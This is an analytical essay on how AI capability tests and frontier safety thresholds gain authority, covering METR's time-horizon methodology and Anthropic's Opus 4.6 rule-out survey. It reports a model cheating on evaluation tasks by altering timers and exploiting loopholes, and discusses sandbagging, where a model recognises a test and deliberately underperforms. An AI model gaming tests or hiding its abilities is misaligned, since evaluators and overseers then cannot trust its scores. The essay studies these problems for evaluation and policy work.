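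For these reasons, supporters of compute thresholds want them only as a first filter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Capability tests measure danger more directly but are harder to carry out, so regulators would require them only for models above the compute threshold. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) defend a crude filter where it leads only to a duty such as registering a model, since a company wrongly caught by it then faces little more than paperwork. The same filter would be much harder to justify if it led to a ban.

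### Porter's conditions in AI

Porter found strict rules where experts had little standing and had to answer to suspicious outsiders. The people who tested AI models for catastrophic dangers in 2023 had hardly begun to form a profession, whereas American accountants already had their own institute in 1929. METR called the science of such tests "very new" and could not promise that they would catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, telling a Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI systems was "in its infancy". No evaluator yet had a long record of good judgment that outsiders could be asked to trust.

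Experts also disagreed in public about how dangerous AI was. Some wanted to halt its development. Others, such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, thought it meaningless to put a probability on the risk from highly advanced AI, because there were no past cases to learn from. METR designed its proposal to appeal both to people who thought AI could be extremely dangerous and to people who thought it too early to worry. According to Painter, conditional red lines let the two sides "sidestep that debate". A company plans its response in advance but has to act only if its models reach the threshold, which they never will if the sceptics are right.

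Suppose a company must install $50 million of safeguards only if a model passes the threshold within two years. A sceptical director who puts the chance at 2 per cent expects the policy to cost $1 million on average. A worried colleague who puts it at 60 per cent thinks the safeguards will probably be needed and is glad to have them promised. Both can vote for the policy if they will later accept the same evidence that a model has passed. A panel of experts might repeat the same disagreement, whereas a test with a pass mark chosen in advance seems to avoid it.

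Companies were also judging their own products, and many outside experts had ties to them. A prominent article by seventeen researchers called for strong evidence before any far-reaching regulation of AI. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. Such ties make it harder for outsiders to settle a question by asking what the experts agree on, even though they do not make an argument wrong. METR's proposal therefore included ways for outsiders to check that a company was keeping its commitments and to criticise its policy.

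People were suspicious of both hype and alarmism about AI. A company that warns about its model's dangerous abilities is also advertising how powerful the model is. The investor Martin Casado called for policy based on evidence instead of "existential angst", and by October 2026 President Trump had dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax", according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. People who distrust each other's motives can at least check which tasks a model completed, even though a test result cannot settle how dangerous AI is.

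Officials also had to defend their decisions to people who might lose from them. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and said that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". In Europe, civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its new powers firmly, Soares reports, while Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced a fine for Google under another law. An official under such pressure is safer pointing to a threshold than to a personal opinion. Casper and colleagues write that demands for more evidence can be used to delay regulation, as they were for tobacco, so an official who asks for numbers may not want to act on them.

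Porter's condition of weakness fits AI less well. The leading developers are rich and employ much of the available expertise, and no regulator forced them to write the first frameworks. They resemble the American accountants who set up their own standards board to forestall regulators. Anthropic hoped that policies like its own would become voluntary industry standards or inform later laws. METR said it did not intend its proposal as a substitute for regulation. It had revised the passage on this point after readers worried that it would give the opposite impression.

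Some of the distrust was inside the companies. Anthropic wanted its policy to be a "forcing function", so that a growing staff would treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model. Painter explains that executives tend to see product development as essential to a company and safety work as a welcome extra, until a rule means that missing safeguards can delay the next model. This resembles the moral programme of the scientists Daston and Galison describe, who also restrained themselves, but a company's rule mostly restrains some employees on behalf of others.

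Even when they have numbers, people inside a company still need to persuade one another. *Trust in Data Science* (2018), by Passi and Jackson, draws on six months of fieldwork with data scientists at a large American internet company. Passi and Jackson found that data scientists and managers came to trust a model's results partly through negotiation, weighing performance figures against each other's experience. The models they studied had ordinary business uses, such as predicting which customers would leave, so the study is only indirect evidence about safety tests.

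### Tests that borrow the authority of standards

Abdu and Jacobs think AI tests have gained unearned authority. They start from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of a technical standard as an agreed way of doing something, developed by experts in the subject and usually approved by a recognised body. Formal bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization have voting procedures, rules on balanced representation and ways of handling objections, so the people affected by a standard have some chance to influence it.

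Abdu and Jacobs argue that people in other industries first agree on a standard and then test whether a product meets it. A fire door, for example, might have to hold back flames for 30 minutes, and a laboratory burns a sample to check. With AI, a company or research group often releases a test before anyone has agreed what counts as safe, and the test then takes the place of an agreed standard. Because new tests appear constantly and nobody has settled which to use for what, a developer can choose the ones that suit it.

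They call this confusion of tests with standards "the standards metaphor", and they find it in government as well as in industry. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made evaluations central to its work. Painter uses similar language when he calls the published frameworks a "pseudo-standard" for comparing very different companies, though by adding "pseudo" he concedes part of the argument.

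In the passage they quote from Amodei's testimony, he asks for money for measurement so that a testing regime will work. They interpret this as a case for delaying regulation until the science of testing matures, but it is also compatible with wanting regulation soon. They also discuss tests for bias, privacy and child safety together with tests for catastrophic dangers, although the public has more to contribute on what counts as a stereotype than on whether a model can help to culture a virus. The European code of practice is a partial exception to their account, because companies and civil society commented on it as it went through several drafts.

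Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge that formal standards have faults too. Large companies have dominated some committees, and since the 1980s small groups of firms have often bypassed wide consultation to work faster. Abdu and Jacobs doubt that making tests more like standards would be enough. Above all, they call for people with relevant expertise and people affected by AI systems to help decide what the tests are for. The Green Book on river projects was at least an attempt to negotiate a common method, even if the agencies did not keep to it.

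### Rival explanations

Machine learning's existing culture of scored tests explains well why the capability tests took a numeric form, without any appeal to distrust. For years researchers had measured progress with benchmarks, shared sets of tasks that let them rank models on a single scale. When policymakers asked how to recognise a dangerous model, researchers naturally offered the kind of tool they knew how to build. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of safety benchmarks in which about 46 per cent dated from 2023 alone. But benchmarks had existed for decades without deciding whether a company could release a product, so something else must explain why people attached consequences to the scores.

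Low cost is another possible reason. Eriksson and colleagues point out that a developer can run an automated benchmark many times during training and get quick results. But the tests that matter most for dangerous abilities are often expensive. Painter explains that researchers can spend months inventing tasks that would take a human expert an eight-hour working day. When METR tried such tasks, models did roughly as well as the experts had done in their first two hours, and he thought that models might soon master them. It would have been cheaper for a company to ask a few of its own scientists for an opinion.

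The best-documented motive for using compute thresholds is that they are easy to administer, a reason Heim and Koessler give openly. Regulators also have few staff. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when the Commission gained its enforcement powers, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. But Heim and Koessler reject capability tests as a first filter because such tests are hard to carry out. Convenience therefore explains the compute threshold much better than the capability tests.

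Companies also use scores to sell products. Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre describe benchmarks as central to the marketing of new models, and cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computation to do well on one of them. Incentives are more mixed for tests of dangerous abilities, because a high score may impress customers but can also oblige the company, under a frontier safety framework, to pay for safeguards or delay a launch. A company that cared only about sales would have little reason to make such commitments.

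These explanations are compatible with Porter's. The tools came from benchmark culture, and compute was a convenient first filter. The designers say they also wanted a policy that people with opposed forecasts could accept and that would bind their own companies, and METR wanted outsiders to be able to verify the commitments. Painter also reports that companies often asked METR which tests could stand in for each threshold, which helps to explain how thresholds written in words came to depend on scores. The claim that developers and officials preferred tests because outsiders would not accept expert judgment is an inference from Porter's historical cases. It fits the circumstances of 2023, but neither METR nor Anthropic gives it as the reason, and testing it properly would require minutes or interviews from the time.

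### What outsiders can do with a number

The best argument for numeric tests is that outsiders can dispute them in detail. The Lewis group could find the arbitrary average in the control-rod calculation because Rasmussen's team had shown the steps. If the team had reported only that experienced engineers considered the rods reliable, the reviewers would have had to challenge the engineers' competence or accept their word.

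Outsiders have challenged AI companies in the same way. Painter describes how his colleague Luca Righetti examined OpenAI's tests of whether its models could help people make biological weapons. Painter distinguishes between exploring what a model can do and establishing that its ability is limited, which requires giving it increasingly hard tasks until it starts to fail. Suppose a company reports that its model solved 19 of 20 laboratory problems and concludes that the model is not yet dangerous. A biologist who has never met the company's staff can object that solving nearly every problem does not establish a limit, and can ask for harder problems.

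Numbers also make it easier to compare companies and to notice when one changes its position. If a framework names a test and a pass mark before training begins, the company cannot quietly choose a more lenient mark after seeing the result. This protects the public, much as setting a drug trial's standard in advance guards against the drug company's favourable reading of the results. It also protects a careful company, which can show critics that it applied the same rule to profitable and unprofitable models.

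These benefits depend on how much a company publishes and on whether anyone competent reads it. A score published without the tasks and test conditions gives an outsider little more to work with than a statement of confidence. Painter warned in February 2025 that companies might publish long, detailed evaluations that nobody outside read closely. One of METR's draft goals for that year was to increase outside scrutiny of whether the tests set an upper limit on what a model could do.

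## The expert decisions inside a capability score

To judge whether a test sets an upper limit on what a model can do, an outsider has to know how people built it. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is a good example. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model often works several times faster than the person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

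### From a feared harm to a set of tasks

Evaluators first have to decide which harm to test for. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for those dangers, and try to get the model to do them. METR has used the time horizon to assess two dangers, that AI might automate AI research and that a model might copy itself and keep running outside anyone's control. Evaluators can learn little from the horizon about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

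If evaluators overlook a danger at this stage, no later step will reveal it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that most of the twelve companies they studied made almost no commitment to look for dangers outside familiar categories such as hacking and biological weapons.

The tasks must also be a good proxy for the harm. Barnett and Thiergart point out that failure on a task is reassuring only if a model would need to succeed at it to cause the harm. For example, a model might fail a test of writing new code to break into a company's network but still get in by persuading an employee to reveal a password.

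METR's tasks come from software engineering and research and take people between one second and 16 hours, as METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) explains. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three collections of tasks because no existing test was both easy enough for the weakest models and hard enough for the strongest.

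The choice of tasks changes the result. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15. It also revised 53 others, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was wrong. Although neither model had changed, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thought the new suite was better, but acknowledged having no rigid criteria for selecting tasks and said the new tasks probably differed somewhat in difficulty.

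METR also needed tasks that a computer could score. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's admission that this requirement makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for sensible value judgments. Few of the tasks carry a severe penalty for a mistake, and none involves working with or against other AI agents. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanical scoring biases tests towards work with clear-cut answers.

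Naam cites OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026. Months earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half of 12-hour tasks. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and OpenAI chose and measured its own tasks. But METR has also found that agents do much worse when people assess their work as a whole than when it is checked automatically.

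The score also depends heavily on the mix of tasks. By OpenAI's figures, its agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. A test with equal numbers of both would give a score of 52 per cent, and one with four coding tasks for every monitoring task would give 36 per cent.

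### Who writes the tasks and times the humans

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes a METR task whose specification, about 3,000 words long, calls for a program that matches payments across time zones and currencies without counting any twice. Experts proposed, checked and edited such tasks over several rounds. Marcus criticizes METR's chart but praises the experts' work.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, explain why hard tasks need such authors. In their model, the power of a task to separate one AI system from another is

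φ(θ − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

where θ is the task's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best models, and *z* is how far the task has leaked or become predictable, from 0 to 1. The function φ is highest when difficulty equals ability. A task that every model solves, or that every model fails, cannot separate them. As models improve, useful tasks therefore have to become harder, and fewer people can write them. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost rises ever more steeply. Their evidence that such experts are scarce comes from micro1, a platform for this kind of work, so it may not represent experts in general.

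AI models have not yet replaced these authors. In METR's November 2026 update, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's researchers, who write evaluations for a living, used their trained judgment to score them. They found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Later users can easily forget the judgment that went into a test. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a dataset that researchers have used since the 1980s to test whether programs can tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. Its labels came from an expert field guide. Whoever prepared the data put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class, a sensible precaution for foragers. But the dataset does not record which ones these were, so a program that correctly calls one of them edible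 is marked wrong.

METR also needs to know how long each task takes people. It hires skilled professionals in fields such as software engineering and machine learning, and pays them extra for speed or success. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people finish a task in 2, 4 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, or 4 hours. If a fourth person gives up, her attempt is left out. Had she needed 16 hours to finish, including that time would raise the figure to about 5.7 hours. Leaving out failures can therefore make hard tasks look shorter than they are, and make models look less capable. Witkin objects that METR's sample of people was also very small and drawn from its own peers.

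METR estimated the times for most of its longest tasks. In January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The older suite had measured times for 6 of 14 such tasks, so METR more than doubled the number of long tasks but relied more heavily on estimates. If the estimates near a model's horizon are all half the true times, the calculated horizon will also be about half its true length.

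### How hard to push the model

Evaluators next try to get the model to show its full ability, a step they call elicitation. They write instructions, give the model tools, and run it inside software that lets it act step by step. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR ran each model about eight times on each task.

METR tested the effect of this software when it replaced its own system, Vivaria, with the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. On the same tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164. The uncertainty ranges were wide, but o3's higher success rate in Vivaria was statistically significant, and METR thought o3 had shown slightly more of its ability there.

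Someone also has to decide when to stop trying. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can justify a stopping point when the danger is misuse, if they have better access to the model than any attacker would. They could test a version without safety training, while the public gets only a monitored service. If the danger is that the model will act on its own, evaluators need to come close to the limit of its ability, and Barnett and Thiergart do not think anyone yet knows how to show that they have done so.

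### Turning successes into a time horizon

In 2025, METR found that the best models completed almost all tasks that took people less than four minutes, but fewer than a tenth of those that took more than about four hours. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed summarising this pattern by the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. To find it, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

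P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and *b* is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half. The logarithms count doublings, so going from one hour to two has the same effect on the model's odds as going from eight hours to sixteen.

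On METR's older suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes. These two figures imply a slope of about 0.41, so the odds of success fall by a third each time the task doubles in length, for example from even at 4 hours 49 minutes to two to three at 9 hours 38 minutes.

Which success rate matters depends on the harm. An attacker who can check the model's work and try again may need only 50 per cent or much less. A company that lets a model run its payroll unsupervised needs far more than 80 per cent. The fitted curve would put Opus 4.5's 99 per cent horizon at about seven seconds, which seems too pessimistic, since METR had already found earlier models reliable on tasks of a few minutes. METR does not publish a 99 per cent figure. It would need many more very short tasks to estimate one, and a few broken tasks could change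 the result.

Experts also choose the shape of the curve. Fithian recalculated the horizons of 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily elsewhere. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. His estimates also predicted results better in his statistical checks.

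Even with all these choices fixed, the result can be very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could show its upper limit.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Cheating here means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole, such as altering the timer when the task is to make a program run faster.

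METR normally counts such an attempt as a failure, which gave Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours. When it counted the attempts as successes, the horizon was over 270 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate was about 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

There is a case for each rule. A model that altered the timer did not make the program faster, so it failed the task. But it might have been able to do the work honestly, in which case counting the attempt as a failure understates its ability. Counting it as a success gives credit for work nobody has seen the model do, although skill at finding loopholes may be dangerous in itself. Discarding the attempt seems neutral, but Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that METR lost data from some of its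 most informative tasks this way, which helps explain the very wide range.

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals roughly a year and a half of progress, and it comes entirely from how METR scored the same attempts. METR also had to decide which attempts counted as cheating. It set its usual scoring rule before it tested Sol, so it did not choose the lowest figure to suit OpenAI, but a rule chosen in advance can still work poorly for an unusual model.

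METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In the update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe the abilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people on one of the new tasks, which was to score philosophical arguments. Open-ended tasks are closer to real research than tasks with an automatic check, but they often need experts to judge the answers as well as write the questions.

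### Verbal thresholds and numeric scores

After calculating a score, someone has to decide what it means for safety. In late 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350, and called the model a "low-risk incremental improvement". METR also considered whether OpenAI had changed the model's design or training in ways that mattered for risk. The horizon supported the low-risk conclusion, but METR still had to judge how long a horizon would be dangerous.

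AI developers often word their capability thresholds in ways that no test score alone can show a model has met. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how three companies define a dangerous ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" level includes automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Google DeepMind refers to "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic never set an exact threshold and dropped its cyberattack category in February 2026, although it still tests for the ability.

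If a model completes 25 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network, someone applying OpenAI's wording must decide whether the simulated network was reasonably hardened and whether 25 steps are enough. Someone applying Google DeepMind's wording must estimate how much more harm attackers would do with the model than without it. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the same ability could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

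They propose translating such wording into expected harm, which for each kind of attack is

number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

Suppose criminals make 100,000 attempts a year, 1 per cent succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected harm is $200 million. If a model raises the success rate to 1.5 per cent, it adds $100 million. If it also lets criminals make twice as many attempts, the total increase is $400 million. A capability test may help estimate the change in the success rate, but it cannot show how many more people would attempt an attack. Anterola and colleagues' formula, like the Corps of Engineers' benefit-cost ratio, makes such assumptions visible but does not supply their values. The researchers say their own values for cyberattacks are only illustrative, and they found too little evidence to propose any figure for biological weapons.

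Vague wording is common across the industry. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The totals ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. For important steps such as pausing development, most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are also judgments, but they published a quotation and their reasoning for each one.

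Putting a number in the threshold does not remove the problem. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has set its threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 the company said it did not believe its models had reached this point. METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8.

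Whether a rate of 1.9 crosses a threshold of 2 depends on rounding and on whether the threshold counts the total speed-up or only AI's share of it. METR's best overall guess was that progress had doubled and that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from AI. By that estimate, Anthropic had reached the threshold if it counts the total speed-up, but not if it counts only AI's share, which gives a rate of about 1.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold.

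### Reading a low score

A high score is fairly good evidence of ability, because a model is unlikely to complete a day's programming by accident. If evaluators have ruled out cheating, they know the model can do the task. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the evaluators may have given it poor tools or a broken task. The model may also have refused because its training discourages dangerous requests, in which case a differently worded request might succeed.

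A model may also recognise a test from signs that the situation is artificial, such as a company whose files all date from the same afternoon. It could then deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Recognising a test does not prove that the model sandbagged, but researchers cannot tell from the score alone whether it was unable to do the task or deliberately failed it.

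An evaluator's reading of a low score depends on how likely she thinks the model is to hold back. Suppose she thinks before the test that a model is as likely as not to have a dangerous ability. If it lacks the ability, it will certainly score low. If it has the ability, it will score low only by holding back. If she puts the chance that a model with the ability would hold back at 2 per cent, a low score leaves about a 2 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. If she puts it at 30 per cent, the remaining chance is about 23 per cent. Two evaluators can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same low score rules out the danger.

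Evaluators can look for other evidence that a model is deliberately underperforming. They can search its chain of thought, the text it produces as it works through a problem, for signs that it has recognised a test. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's chain of thought. Evaluators can also make the test more realistic, or train the model on similar tasks and see whether its score suddenly jumps. Each check requires interpretation. A model could write "this may be a test" before a deliberate failure or an honest attempt, and it could hold back without mentioning it. Barnett and Thiergart list strategic underperformance among the reasons evaluators cannot yet show that they have found the full extent of a model's ability to act on its own.

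### Are recorded decisions easier to check?

Defenders of capability tests can reply that any assessment of danger involves decisions like these, and that a test at least records many of them. METR's work gives this reply some support. Fithian could replace METR's curve with his own, and Witkin could use METR's list of differences between its tasks and real work. Because METR published all three values for Sol, readers know that the result depends on how METR treats cheating.

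But the reply compares a recorded test with an unrecorded opinion. Experts can record their opinions too, as the panels behind the NRC's 1990 reactor study did, so the test's advantage comes mostly from the record. A test has the further advantage that someone else can rerun it, at least if they have the same tasks and access to the model.

A recorded decision can also be a bad one. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and outside experts to review them. They say that if the assumptions lack a good justification, nobody should use the test to argue that a model is safe, and regulators should halt development. They admit that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, so their rule might stop much of the industry. A regulator could require developers to publish their assumptions without adopting this rule.

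Some decisions have to stay partly secret. According to Marcus, METR keeps most of its tasks unpublished so that developers cannot train models on them. Esposito and Zhang argue that publishing a test's procedures makes it more trustworthy, but publishing its tasks ruins it. Outsiders can then criticise METR's rule on cheating but cannot check whether an unpublished task was fair. Esposito and Zhang recommend independent oversight of the hidden tasks, so the public would have to trust another group of experts.

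Companies also limit what evaluators may publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on Sol. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the company's speed-up, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR admitted that readers therefore had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

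## Open reliance on expert judgment once the tests stopped discriminating

Anthropic had already asked outsiders to rely on judgment in February 2026, when it released its model Claude Opus 4.6. Under its policy at the time, a model would cross the threshold for automated AI research if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic had to show that Opus 4.6 was clearly below this threshold, a finding called a rule-out, or meet further safety requirements. But most of the tests it had built for this purpose were saturated, meaning the model scored so high that the results no longer separated safe from dangerous ability.

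### Tests that were too easy and too narrow

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the tests of Opus 4.6 and the reasons for releasing it, describes a task of speeding up machine-learning code. Anthropic set the pass mark at a 100-fold speedup and estimated that an expert would need about 8 hours to reach 200-fold and about 40 hours to reach 300-fold. Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the standard scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and act step by step, and 427-fold with an experimental one. Because the model was the same in both cases, Anthropic could not assume that its standard scaffold brought out the model's full ability on other tasks.

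Opus 4.6 passed most of these advanced tests but narrowly failed an easier one. It solved an average of 21.24 of the 45 programming problems that Anthropic used for a lower checkpoint, and it needed more than 22.5 to pass.

None of the scores on Anthropic's tests could show that the model had crossed the threshold, because the tests covered short tasks with clear goals. A researcher has to manage a week of ambiguous work and know what matters to colleagues. The tests were also too easy to rule out that the model could do this.

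In biology, an experiment with human participants still gave a clear result. Participants wrote a virology laboratory procedure with help from Opus 4.6, and their procedures contained an average of 6.6 errors serious enough to make them fail. Anthropic would have stopped treating the test as reassuring if the average had fallen to 1.8. The result is hard to compare with the previous model's, because participants in that experiment had four days instead of three. Anthropic also had more than a dozen biology experts probe Opus 4.6, and it still described the rule-out as less clear than it would like.

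### The survey of sixteen employees

For AI research, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. The survey asked whether better scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not chosen "unlikely", because several had given other answers inconsistent with that choice. Some, for example, doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

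Checking only the answers that suggest danger can correct a mistaken yes but not a mistaken no. Suppose that 4 of 16 people think a model could replace a researcher, the other 12 don't, and a quarter of each group gives the wrong answer because they misread the question. Three of the 4 and three of the 12 then say yes, for a total of six. If the company talks only to those six, the three who said yes by mistake correct themselves and the count falls to three. The correct count is four, but the company misses the person who said no by mistake.

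Earlier surveys had concentrated on the staff who used Claude most, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. This time Anthropic included people from infrastructure and maintenance, who gave a broader picture but may have known the model less well. Respondents' estimates of how much Claude raised their productivity ranged from 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100 and a mean of 152. If all 16 answered and only one said 700, the mean without that answer would be about 115.

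The written comments were more informative than the yes-or-no count. Staff said the model sometimes finished a week's work in less than a day with some help. They also said it lacked the taste to find simple solutions, was poor at revising a plan in light of new information, and lost track of large codebases. A manager could use such remarks to decide what to test next. But Anthropic had not set in advance how many yes answers would count as crossing the threshold. It expected "many", from most or all parts of the company, and acknowledged that its case was weaker than for any earlier model.

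*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical analysis of the system card, objects that the finding rested on a small internal survey and impressions instead of hard evidence. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, was also alarmed that Anthropic had gone ahead on this basis and thought its system for assigning safety levels had broken down. But he agreed with releasing the model under the existing safeguards and considered other companies' systems worse.

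### METR's review

Later that month, Anthropic used the survey again in a report on its models' overall risks. It argued that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined this argument. METR had access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. It began the review on 6 March and sent Anthropic the final text on 27 April.

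One of METR's main criticisms was that the lowest answer on the form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40 per cent would have ticked the same box as sixteen who put it at zero. Anthropic wanted to show that a catastrophe was very unlikely, and a 40 per cent chance of automating researchers' work would not have supported that. METR suggested adding an option such as "below 1 per cent" or letting people write in a figure.

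METR also doubted that employees can judge how AI affects their own work. In a randomised trial it published in July 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how useful Opus 4.6 was, but it shows that people who use a tool every day can be wrong even about whether it helps.

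The wording of the survey may have encouraged low answers. The title included the safety level in question, the opening line described the survey as a main input for ruling that level in or out, and the main question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered both the wording and the follow-up conversations minor problems. It had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, but it had seen only summaries of what they said.

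METR considered the sample size a minor weakness too. If the 16 had been chosen at random and had all said no, Anthropic could have been 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 17 per cent of its technical staff would say yes. Asking more people would have narrowed that range, but the people asked would still have had no way to tell a 1 per cent chance from a 40 per cent one.

METR also found that Anthropic had miscounted. One of the five employees never directly answered the question after the follow-up, but Anthropic counted this person among those who thought the model fell short. An accurate summary would have reported fifteen answers below 50 per cent and one missing.

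Some of METR's objections would have applied even to a perfect survey. The question was about replacing researchers completely, but AI could greatly speed up progress before then, for example by running and analysing all the experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic also assumed that dangerous automation would appear in AI research before it did in fields such as biology. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted an argument for it.

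METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had only the report's evidence. The months of public use are useful evidence about the model, but they cannot justify the original decision, because Anthropic did not have them to draw on in February.

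METR (2026) published the review on 8 May in two versions, one of which allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing from the text. It had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if none had appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to let a company remove sensitive details but not block a review.

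### A way around the threshold

Anthropic had tried to make its decision depend less on the survey. A model above the threshold would have needed stronger security, which was already in place, and a written argument that the company had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic decided to write the argument without settling whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. The *Sabotage Risk Report*, published a few days after the model's release, repeats that Anthropic wanted to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities".

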